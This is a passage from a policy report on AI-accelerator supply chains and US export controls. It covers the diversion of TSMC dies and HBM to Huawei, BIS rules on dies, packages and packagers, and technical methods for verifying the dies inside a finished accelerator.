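In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over its work for Sophgo. Cao (2025), summarising the report for Bloomberg in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would be resolved. The Commerce Department had not yet taken official action. Tom's Hardware explained that the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Twice Epoch AI's figure of $500 million is $1 billion, so the reported sum may have been the legal maximum.

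Some later articles treated the fine as a fact. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* stated in October 2025 that TSMC "got fined $1 billion". This is almost certainly wrong. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, described a $252 million fine paid by the equipment maker Applied Materials as its second-highest ever (BIS, 2026). Seagate's $300 million fine in 2023 was larger, so a billion-dollar fine for TSMC would have made the Applied Materials fine the third-highest.

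The February statement does not rule out a smaller or later penalty for TSMC. The agency has continued to pursue other companies for their dealings with Huawei. In June, BIS (2026) announced that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments worth about $72 million to Huawei or its affiliates.

### Memory

Huawei also needed HBM for each accelerator, and most of it seems to have entered China before the United States restricted sales there. The US government announced the restriction on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but suppliers had months to prepare because Bloomberg had reported the plan in August.

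Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. They estimate a total of 13 million stacks when other suppliers and routes are included. CSIS's industry sources had said earlier that Huawei had enough stacks for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies.

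Samsung told Bloomberg that it follows US export rules and has no business relationship with companies restricted under those rules. SK Hynix said it stopped all transactions with Huawei in 2020. Bloomberg could not establish how or when Huawei obtained either company's memory. As with the dies, the manufacturers may have accurate records of their first sale but no record of any resale.

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. The 13 million stacks would therefore fill about 1.6 million packages, of which 1.2 million would work at a 75% survival rate. Epoch AI assumes that only 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, enough for 1.3 million packages, or 975,000 working 910Cs at the same survival rate. The 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.09 million working 910Cs, so on these assumptions Huawei would have run out of memory before it ran out of dies.

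The survival rate also affects how much memory was left for 2026, because a failed package uses up its stacks unless someone can recover them. Epoch AI calculates the remainder in three steps:

- Huawei starts with 10.4 million stacks, its assumed 80% share of the stockpile.
- It makes about 300,000 working 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 working 910Cs with eight. These contain 6.1 million stacks, but if only 80% of packages survive, making them uses 7.6 million.
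- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would fill 350,000 packages, which would yield 280,000 more working 910Cs.

If 75% of packages survive instead, the same calculation gives only 215,000. A small drop in the survival rate has a large effect because it both raises the amount of memory already used and lowers the output from what remains.

HBM also reportedly continued to reach China after the restriction inside simple packages, from which it was later recovered. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips containing HBM. They believe the trade stopped after they exposed it in 2025. Notebookcheck repeats the claim about recovery, but it cites SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg.

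Epoch AI describes the two companies' role as alleged. It estimates the amount of memory by treating unusually high revenue at the companies as income from smuggling, and calls the result "highly speculative". The revenue could have other causes. The memory TechInsights found in the 910C teardown could also have come from the stockpile. The reports are plausible, but none of this evidence confirms them.

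If the allegation is true, it reveals a weakness in registries that stop tracking a memory stack once it is packaged. The assembly record would correctly link the stack to the simple package but would not show its later removal, so an auditor would count the memory as used when it was available for an accelerator.

### The Ascend 950

By 2026, Huawei was moving to a product that depended much less on foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two compute dies made by SMIC with its 7-nanometre-class N+3 process. Each measures about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for a die in the 910C. Smaller dies have better yields, which matters more to Huawei now that it has to rely on SMIC, whose yields are lower than TSMC's.

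Huawei split the 950 into two versions with the same compute dies but different memory. The 950PR went into mass production early in 2026. Epoch AI infers that it uses slower memory related to the type used in phones and laptops, probably from the Chinese company CXMT. In an image said to show the 950PR, the memory appears to sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM, which supports this inference. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory. Epoch AI expects most of that memory to come from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC.

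Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.5 million accelerators:

| Product | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the total, 510,000 units, would use foreign memory. The number of 910Cs is especially uncertain. Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Huawei may have had more of the old memory and dies left for 2026.

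An Ascend 950 with Chinese dies and memory can have a complete production record, but the record would be in China. A registry based on data from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would contain nothing about it. Other parts of Huawei's systems may still contain foreign dies. Patel and colleagues believe shell companies have continued to order network switches and central processors for Huawei from TSMC. TSMC says it complies with all export rules.

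### Why controls on finished accelerators miss these parts

Many proposed controls begin once an accelerator is complete. One example is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require powerful AI chips to have security features, including location verification, before export. These features could help find a smuggled NVIDIA server, because its accelerators already have serial numbers and cryptographic keys when they leave the supply chain.

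On-chip location verification would not have helped with the Sophgo dies. They left TSMC as parts, and a die diverted before packaging becomes a registered accelerator only if its new owner chooses to register it. The dies eventually went into Huawei's own product, so Huawei would have controlled the firmware and keys, and a US agency could not expect such a device to report its location.

A register that began at the wafer test could have revealed the problem earlier, because millions of dies under Sophgo's name would have had no assembly record. Sophgo could have claimed that the dies were in storage or had failed, so an auditor would have needed to see them. The auditor could also have asked Sophgo to explain any lack of plans to buy memory, since 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks at four per 910B.

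The foundry can check even earlier because it has the design of every die it makes. If Tom's Hardware was right that Sophgo's die was the compute die of the original Ascend 910, TSMC had made the same die for Huawei until 2020 and could have found the match in its own files. The United States has since tightened its rules for foundries. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reports that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's description of a chip's performance. CSIS warns that even a designer with US approval could be tempted to buy dies for Huawei, and that Huawei might try to get dies the same way from Samsung or Intel.

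A new registry would also have to account for existing dies. Huawei's stock lasted far longer than the usual ten weeks or so between a finished die and a sale. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, but Patel and colleagues expected the dies to last until around the middle of 2026. An accelerator assembled in 2026 could contain dies more than 18 months old, and a registry that started in 2025 would have no record of them.

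## How do export rules treat dies, packages and packagers?

US export rules set performance limits for finished chips, but a foundry often delivers dies that another company packages later. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools, so its rules apply to TSMC and Samsung as well as American firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also regulated the step between foundry and packager since January 2025, and it tightened those rules in November 2026.

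### Why a performance limit is hard to apply to a die

The main limit for AI chips uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP). It depends on how many calculations the chip can do per second and on the length of the numbers it works with:

*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × length of the numbers in bits*

A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. At that level it falls under entry 3A090.a of the US control list, the strictest class for AI chips. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with advanced processes.

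Both figures depend on what else is in the package, so a foundry that knows about only one die cannot calculate either. If a die has a TPP of 1,500, it is below every limit in the entry, but a package with four of these dies has a TPP of 6,000, well above the 4,800 limit. Adding a die can also lower performance density. A package with a TPP of 3,000 and 500 square millimetres of advanced logic has a density of 6, but adding a 100-square-millimetre input/output die lowers it to 5 and takes the package out of 3A090.a.

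In October 2023, BIS began telling foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes how a buyer could get around this guidance by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then hiring an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limit. BIS also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach the limit by themselves.

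Foundries that do their own packaging also have difficulty determining a chip's performance. Their contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. BIS therefore chose two properties that are easier to check, the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and packager can work out together. Neither measures AI performance, so the test also covers large chips that have nothing to do with AI.

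### The presumption and how to overcome it

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or OSAT exporting an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. "Advanced" means made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Many phone and laptop chips meet this definition. The presumption does not apply to later sellers, such as server makers.

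BIS accepts three kinds of evidence that a chip is not covered by 3A090.a:

- An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet, or another statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, that puts it below the limits.
- The foundry packages the die itself and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors. The work must take place outside Macau and a group of countries known as D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China.
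- An approved OSAT packages the die and makes the same attestation about the transistors.

An assurance from any other customer is not enough. The Sophgo dies would probably have failed this test regardless of their transistor count, because Sophgo was a Chinese designer and received the dies unpackaged.

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. Applicants must disclose their ownership and the advanced chips they plan to make, and they must agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A company cannot join if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

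"Authorised" designers were a wider group. At first, companies headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries, A:1 and A:5, qualified if they agreed to give the foundry information for its reports to BIS. After 13 April 2026, the January text also required a designer to apply for the approved list, and its authorised status ended 180 days after it applied. Authorisation thus became a temporary status for companies awaiting a decision.

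The list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, among them ASE, Amkor and Powertech. It also included TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which have their own foundries. BIS compiled the list from companies that already packaged advanced logic chips, then vetted each one.

BIS required a trusted designer or a trusted packager but not both, so an approved designer's datasheet is valid whoever packages the chip. For example, AMD's joint venture in Penang has a Chinese majority owner, so it presumably could not become an approved OSAT. But AMD is an approved designer, and its datasheet for an ordinary processor would overcome the presumption even if the joint venture packaged it. This example is an inference from the lists and the plant's ownership; BIS does not discuss it.

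A real AI accelerator exceeds the limits, so it cannot overcome the presumption, and NVIDIA's approved status does not change this. Controlled dies still have to cross borders during production, which the Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception allows. A company can use the exception to send dies to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage, provided the recipient has no headquarters or ultimate parent in any of those places. In January 2025, BIS limited the exception for 3A090.a chips to those from approved or authorised designers.

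### Counting transistors across a package

The attestations by foundries and OSATs rely on the "aggregated approximated transistor count". This is the sum of the approximated counts for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. For each die, the calculation is:

*approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres*

The foundry can do this without opening the design file. The result may be much higher than the true number because it is based on the whole die being as dense as the process allows. In borderline cases, the foundry or OSAT can instead use standard software to estimate the number from the design's layout file. Memory dies, passive interposers and logic dies made with older processes do not count towards the total.

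To overcome the presumption, the package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, BIS set higher limits of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no figure for 2028, so under a literal reading the limit would return to 30 billion that year, which looks like a drafting mistake. Another paragraph of the same note applies the presumption to packages below the limits, although BIS's explanation makes clear that it meant those above.

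Suppose a process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre. A 200-square-millimetre die then counts as 20 billion transistors and, packaged alone, passes the January 2025 limits. Two of these dies in one package with HBM count as 40 billion, so the package fails, even though the dies are unchanged. The table applies the limits to this case and some others.

| Contents of the package | Count | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 onwards |
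|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-billion die, with HBM | 20 billion | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two 20-billion dies, with HBM | 40 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two 16-billion dies, no HBM | 32 billion | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Two 19-billion dies, no HBM | 38 billion | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Two 20-billion dies, no HBM | 40 billion | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last package fails even in 2029 because its transistor count must be below 40 billion. A package that fails is not necessarily an AI accelerator, and an approved designer can still use a datasheet to show that the package's performance is below the limits.

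AMD's MI300X package has five times the permitted number of transistors, but the average logic die inside it has less than half. Its 153 billion transistors are spread over twelve logic dies, an average of less than 13 billion each. NVIDIA's H100 has more than 80 billion transistors on a single die, so its foundry would immediately notice that it exceeds the limit. Dividing an accelerator into more chiplets makes each die harder to distinguish from an ordinary chip, so a limit on single dies would become less useful as chiplet designs spread.

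### Memory alone and memory in a package

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) gave HBM its own entry, 3A090.c. The entry's threshold is based on "memory bandwidth density", which is the data a stack can transfer in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. A stack with a density above 2 needs a licence for Macau and the D:5 countries, unless a licence exception applies. For example, a stack that covers 100 square millimetres is controlled if it can transfer more than 200 gigabytes per second. The entry also covers a stack attached to its base die, the logic die that serves as its control interface.

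The HBM entry no longer applies once a manufacturer packages the memory with a logic chip, if the package's "dominant function" is processing. The package then counts as a processor, and its TPP and performance density determine whether it is controlled. Under these entries alone, a company could ship HBM to China inside a processor below the performance limits, even though the memory maker could not ship that HBM there separately.

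BIS gives no numerical test for the dominant function. This matters because companies allegedly sent HBM to China inside non-functional chips so that it could be removed later. A chip that cannot compute is hard to describe as mainly a processor, so its memory should still have needed a licence. But a customs officer would have trouble telling such a chip from a working one, because the packages might look the same.

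The formula may leave another gap. For a stack inside a package, BIS divides the stack's bandwidth by the area of the package. A stack that transfers 400 gigabytes per second and covers 100 square millimetres has a density of 4, but putting it in a 250-square-millimetre package would lower the density to 1.6. On a literal reading, the entry would then no longer cover the memory.

### What changed in November 2026

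BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. Much of it concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to 2,500 accelerators with a TPP of 4,800 each. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS never enforced.

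The rule limits how foundries and packagers can use transistor counts. National Law Review (2026) explains that the two kinds of attestation about the finished package no longer work for designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in certain countries. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, where advanced chips already needed a licence, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For these designers, the foundry or OSAT generally has to rely on the designer being approved or authorised.

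| Evidence that a chip is not 3A090.a | Designer with no link to the listed countries | Designer located in, or with its ultimate parent in, a listed country |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet from an approved or authorised designer | Accepted | Accepted, if the designer can get either status |
| Foundry packages the die and attests to the count | Accepted | No longer accepted |
| Approved OSAT packages the die and attests to the count | Accepted | No longer accepted |

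Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor National Law Review mentions a change to the transistor limits. The limit of 30 billion transistors and the higher limits for packages without HBM presumably still apply, but only for designers who can still use an attestation about the package.

Under the January 2025 criteria, a chip designer headquartered in China cannot be approved or authorised, so it seems to have no way left to overcome the presumption. If such a company designed a phone chip with 10 billion transistors, an approved OSAT could, before 19 November, have packaged the chip and confirmed the low count. Now the foundry has to treat it as a data-centre chip and would need a licence to send it to China.

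A new rule also requires a foundry or OSAT to get a licence to export a chip that really is 3A090.a, whatever the destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will immediately disrupt designers based outside Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, because they cannot become authorised. The law firm gives Israel as an example. An Israeli accelerator designer would need approved status, or its foundry would need a licence even for chips going to a friendly country.

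BIS also addressed purchases through intermediaries. An existing control covers advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now states that these words have always included indirect purchases on such a company's behalf, even if someone else receives the chips. It advises companies that have broken the rule to report themselves. A foundry therefore has to check who an order is ultimately for as well as where it will be shipped.

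### Industry's objections and BIS's reasons

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chip companies, commented on the January 2025 rule during its consultation period. SIA (2025) complained that American chipmakers were at a disadvantage because other governments were negotiating trade deals to win markets for their own companies, while the United States had negotiated none. It welcomed the Trump administration's review of US trade and security policy. The complaint is about lost sales and does not address BIS's technical point that packaging can change a die's performance.

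BIS responded to concerns about cost by saying that few foundries can make such chips, so it can put the reporting duty on a handful of companies. It expected the January rule to lead to 375 more licence applications a year. BIS also said the danger "is not hypothetical", because it had seen Chinese companies repeatedly use intermediaries and shell companies to get round the controls.

BIS acknowledges that its quick estimate of a chip's transistor count may be well above the true number. The layout file would give a better figure, but BIS notes that contracts may prevent a foundry from examining design files. A designer with a large but harmless chip may therefore have to reveal more to its foundry or spend time seeking approval. Large companies on BIS's first list avoided this problem, and the burden falls mainly on smaller or newer ones.

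The November changes also affect packagers. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, 이 (2026) reported fears that the changes would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean OSATs. 이 describes approved packaging as a "fast track" that companies had used for orders from designers in third countries, and explains that Washington wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies there. Samsung and the Korean packagers Nepes and SFA Semicon were on BIS's original OSAT list, but their attestations no longer help a customer based in Malaysia or Singapore unless the customer has its own approval or authorisation.

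BIS's original reasoning does not fully explain this change. In January 2025, BIS wrote that a foundry that does its own packaging will "know definitively" whether the product exceeds the transistor limit. The foundry would know this whether the customer was Malaysian or German. In November, BIS justified the change as oversight of companies in certain countries that seek to use advanced chip production elsewhere. That may be a good reason, because BIS cannot tell from a low transistor count who owns the designer or where the chips will end up. But the rule now relies less on measuring the package and more on vetting the company that ordered it.

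### What companies have to record

The January 2025 rule requires a foundry to report to BIS every quarter on the 3A090.a chips it makes for authorised designers, including chips it only presumes to be in that class. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, the product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold. The foundry also attaches a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether the company lacks a website, has ordered more than a firm of its size would need, or is paying more than the market price.

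These reports do not cover approved designers, so TSMC does not have to file them for dies it makes for NVIDIA or AMD. They also do not cover a designer with neither status if its foundry relies on the package's transistor count. BIS expected its new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes each. A record of every die would take far longer unless companies sent it automatically.

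The November rule adds a monthly report for some exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A seller can avoid the new licence requirement for these countries if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must then report the sale. According to National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and end users, the control-list entry, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. All units of a model have the same stock number.

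None of these reports has to include a wafer number, electronic chip ID or package serial number. BIS could learn that a foundry sold 100,000 dies of one type to an authorised designer, but not which packages they went into. The OSAT does not have to report how many dies it received, used and scrapped. If it packaged 80,000 of them and truthfully described every package, BIS could not tell from the reports what happened to the other 20,000.

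On-site reviews could fill part of this gap. Companies that apply for either approved list agree to let US officials check their compliance with export rules, and packagers such as Amkor already have records that link packages to wafers and die positions. However, the January rule does not require packagers to create such records, and the reviews are not meant to count dies. BIS could get much closer to a registry by requiring foundries and OSATs to report the same die IDs, which would let it match deliveries with finished packages.

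## How can anyone check which dies a finished package contains?

Even if foundries and packagers reported every die ID, an inspector would still have to check the finished accelerator against its record. The dies sit under a lid or heat sink, and some have no visible marks. Electronic chip IDs are easy to copy, so an inspector gets better evidence from dies that can prove their identity electronically, or from looking inside the package. Electronic checks take seconds and leave the accelerator usable, so an inspector would normally start with them.

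### Keys and certificates

To prove its identity electronically, a die usually signs a random number sent by the verifier, as in attestation. The verifier also needs a reason to believe that the die's key belongs to a genuine product, so the maker signs a certificate during manufacture that links the die's public key to the product. The verifier then checks both the maker's signature and the die's.

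NVIDIA already uses this method. Every NVIDIA data-centre GPU receives a digital certificate during production, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese news report based on an article in The Register. In late 2026 NVIDIA began requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run software that signs readings such as temperature and power use and sends them to NVIDIA.

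The certificate shows that NVIDIA vouched for a key, but not which factory made the die. The check also fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then use it to pass as the original. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that an attacker with physical access might extract the key with a focused ion beam, which can cut into a circuit, or with a laser scanning microscope. The paper notes that NVIDIA did not design its confidential-computing system, which holds the keys, to resist advanced physical attacks.

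### Physical unclonable functions

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can also authenticate a die, in place of a stored key. One common type, the arbiter PUF, sends a signal down two paths of nearly equal length. Manufacturing differences decide which copy of the signal arrives first, and a small circuit records the result as one bit. The verifier's challenge sets switches along the paths, so a different challenge compares a different pair of paths. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) gives a typical length of 64 to 512 switching stages. Another type of PUF compares the frequencies of small oscillating circuits.

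The maker must first enrol each die by recording its responses to a set of challenges in a trusted place. A verifier can then repeat one of those challenges and compare the new response with the recorded one. Alternatively, the die can turn its PUF response into a key and use the certificate method.

Temperature, voltage and ageing can alter a PUF's response by changing which of two closely timed signals arrives first, so designers repeat each measurement, take a majority vote and correct the remaining errors. An attacker who collects many challenges and responses may be able to train a model that predicts the responses to new challenges. Designers therefore limit the number of responses that leave the chip or release only a hash of them.

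Most PUFs identify one die, but some race signals through the bumps and wires that connect two dies. Replacing either die would probably change the result, so this type could tie an identity to the assembly as well as the silicon. InterPUF puts the PUF in the interposer, where it races signals along pairs of routes between chiplets and combines the results into a 256-bit identifier. The controller can also check for altered wiring by speeding up one route in steps until that route wins, and counting the steps. A route that needs far more or fewer steps than its neighbours may contain an added circuit.

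In simulations, about 46% of InterPUF's response bits differed between devices, close to the ideal of 50%, and 98% stayed the same when measured again. The added circuits took up less than 0.23% of the interposer's area. But InterPUF needs an interposer with switches that can change its routes. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge that these reconfigurable interposers are still a research topic. InterPUF would not work in today's accelerators that use passive interposers, which have no switches.

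### How dies can check each other

An outside verifier may be able to communicate directly with only one die in a package. That die can challenge its neighbours over the internal connections, check their signatures and send the verifier a signed list of the results. The verifier has to trust the reporting die, because faulty or malicious firmware could produce a false list.

In a safer arrangement, the reporting die passes the verifier's random number to every other die and returns each signature unchanged. The reporting die cannot forge a signature without the right key, but it could forward the number to a die in a different package. Valid signatures from two Blackwell dies would show that both are genuine and switched on, but not that they are in the same package. If the assembly record lists which public keys belong together, this fraud is harder because the cheat would have to keep the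 original dies running and connected. Any scheme that relies on signatures alone has these limits.

Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, designed a scheme for packages in which no single die deserves complete trust. It assumes that each chiplet has a signature that is hard to copy, ideally from a PUF, and works as follows:

1. After assembly, each chiplet hides its signature by turning it into a hash.
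2. Several chiplets that the package's assembler has chosen, called integrators, check each other.
3. The integrators that pass then check the remaining chiplets together. They use multi-party computation, in which each holds only part of the secret data and none can reconstruct the whole.
4. If a chiplet fails, a different group of integrators tests it again, where possible over different wires in the interposer.
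5. A chiplet that fails on every route is rejected. If it fails on only some routes, the wiring is the more likely cause.

The added circuits take up as little as 7,000 square micrometres, or 0.48% of the chip area, and a check takes less than a microsecond. The paper gives the extra power as under 0.5% in one place and about 0.56% in another. All these figures come from circuit-design software and simulation, because nobody has reported building the scheme in silicon. If the two area figures refer to the same design, its area is about 1.5 square millimetres. An accelerator's compute die can be more than 500 times larger, so it should have room for such circuits.

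AuthenTree suits a package whose chiplets come from competing suppliers. In a Blackwell or an MI300X, one company designs all the compute dies, and a mistake or secret instruction from that company could affect every integrator at once. A government would also need to get the result out of the package, signed by something it trusts. AuthenTree does not detect Trojans, which are hidden malicious circuits, because a chiplet that contains one can still have a genuine signature.

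### What UCIe and SPDM provide

SPDM, the protocol that AMD lists for its MI300X platform, standardises the messages that one component uses to check another's identity and firmware. *Security Initiative Update*, a set of slides from the IEEE Electronics Packaging Society, lists SPDM as a way to attest the different chiplets in a package. The slides also list Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which protects data as it moves between components.

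Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) is a standard for connecting chiplets from different makers. It can carry PCIe and CXL, two protocols that connect processors to other devices in a server, and has a raw mode for any other protocol that both chiplets support. *ToSHI*, a survey by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, called version 1.0 "silent" on how a package designer should handle security, because UCIe relied on whatever protection PCIe and CXL already had. IEEE EPS later agreed that UCIe could reuse CXL's security features but thought packages with many kinds of chiplet needed more work. UCIe 2.0, released in 2024, added a common system for managing and testing chiplets, so the criticism of version 1.0 may not apply to newer versions.

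Neither standard specifies who issues a die's certificate, when the die gets its key or which dies in a package must have one. The manufacturer also chooses what happens when a die fails the check and whether the result is reported outside the package. IEEE EPS stresses that the protocols depend on good key management, and Vashistha and colleagues found no universal standard or independent body for validating chiplets. NVIDIA joins Blackwell's two dies with its own connection, NV-HBI, so even a strict security rule in UCIe would not automatically apply to them.

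A passive interposer cannot respond to an SPDM request, and a memory stack could do so only if its base die had a key and the necessary logic.

### Fingerprinting H200s

Every compute die differs from the others because of manufacturing variation, and software can measure some of these differences without a special PUF circuit. Tee and Happel tested this on NVIDIA's H200, which has one compute die. Their program runs on the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that do its calculations. In each round, one thread per SM races to increase a shared counter, and the program records the value each thread reads. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies from one GPU to another. A seed number determines which threads compete and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint, and a recording made with one seed can't be reused for another.

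The researchers rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight runs from each set of ten served as the registered fingerprints, and the other two were tests. The program matched each test to the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference.

| Test | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval |
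|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match from two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The result is promising for such a small experiment, but a large registry could still produce many errors. An error rate of 1.5%, the upper end of the interval for paired runs, would mean 315 wrong matches among the 21,000 accelerators in the earlier illustrative count. A larger registry would also contain more GPUs with similar fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect it to need more measurements per GPU.

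The accuracy figures also assume that the tested GPU is one of the 24 in the registry. A real inspector would need to recognise an unregistered GPU, for example by rejecting any match above a certain distance. Fingerprints from the same GPU were usually much closer than those from different GPUs, but some varied widely, so a strict limit would sometimes reject a correct match. The paper does not give an error rate for unregistered GPUs.

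Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive months of use, transport, a restart or a temperature change. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a GPU quickly enough to fake its response.

Other experiments offer limited support. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long each streaming multiprocessor (SM) took to reach the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the die. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across their SMs differed enough to tell them apart every time. Part of the difference may come from which SMs NVIDIA switched off, since each L40 uses 142 of the 144 on its die. With only two GPUs, the experiment gives little evidence of how often different GPUs would have similar patterns.

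Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested stability with a similar method. The timing pattern of an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, barely changed during six hours at full load. Their method scored perfectly at telling apart dies from two different products, but they acknowledge that this does not prove it can separate two GPUs of the same model.

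Judging from the method, the H200 fingerprint identifies only the compute die, because the differences it uses come from SMs that are all on that die. Someone could replace a memory stack without necessarily changing the race between the SMs. On a Blackwell, a similar program could cover both compute dies, but nobody has shown that it would detect a replacement of one of them.

Timing can also give a false impression of how many dies a package has. Alpay and Alpay found that a B200, a Blackwell GPU, has two groups of 74 SMs, and that reading memory on the far side takes 308 cycles instead of 278. They attribute the extra 30 cycles to the connection between the two dies. Yet their H200, which has a single die, also showed two equal groups and a 31-cycle penalty, because NVIDIA divides its cache into two parts. An inspector would need to know the normal pattern for each model before drawing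 conclusions from the timing.

Some methods described as fingerprinting identify only a type of GPU, not an individual unit. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny differences in how GPU models round numbers, which are the same for every unit of a given GPU model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes a method from the research group UnemploymentLabs that looks for patterns in the published weights of AI models. These patterns depend on the number of SMs in the GPUs used for training, 132 for Hopper and 148 for Blackwell's B series, so they suggest only which chip family a developer used.

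### X-ray and acoustic imaging

Electronic checks cover only the parts that respond to them. An extra die that copied data from a wire would not have to respond, but it would take up space and need connections, which an inspector might see in an image.

X-rays pass easily through silicon and less easily through metal. When the dies in a package sit side by side, a simple X-ray image shows the solder bumps and larger wires, and their layout reveals where the dies are. When the dies are stacked, the metal from all the layers overlaps in the image. Computed tomography (CT) partly solves this problem by combining X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model.

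A CT scan that covers a larger area shows less detail. If a detector is 3,000 pixels wide and the package is 60 millimetres wide, each pixel covers 20 micrometres. This is fine enough to show an additional die and many of the solder bumps, but too coarse to show the metal contacts in a hybrid-bonded stack, which can be less than 10 micrometres apart. Zooming in on a small region gives a sharper image, but an inspector would need many scans to cover the package. Ordinary laboratory CT cannot show individual transistors in an advanced die at any useful scale.

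Acoustic microscopy sends ultrasound into the package, usually through water, and records the echoes from boundaries between materials. Air reflects ultrasound strongly, so the method is good at finding gaps, cracks and separated layers. When dies sit side by side, it can show their outlines and possible signs that someone removed and reattached one. Stacked dies are harder to inspect because echoes from thin layers overlap, and a good hybrid bond leaves almost no gap to reflect the sound. The inspector may have to remove the package's lid first.

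Both methods work best when an inspector also scans a trusted accelerator of the same model and production version and looks for differences. A manufacturer may move a bump or change a supplier for ordinary reasons, so a difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

### Teardown

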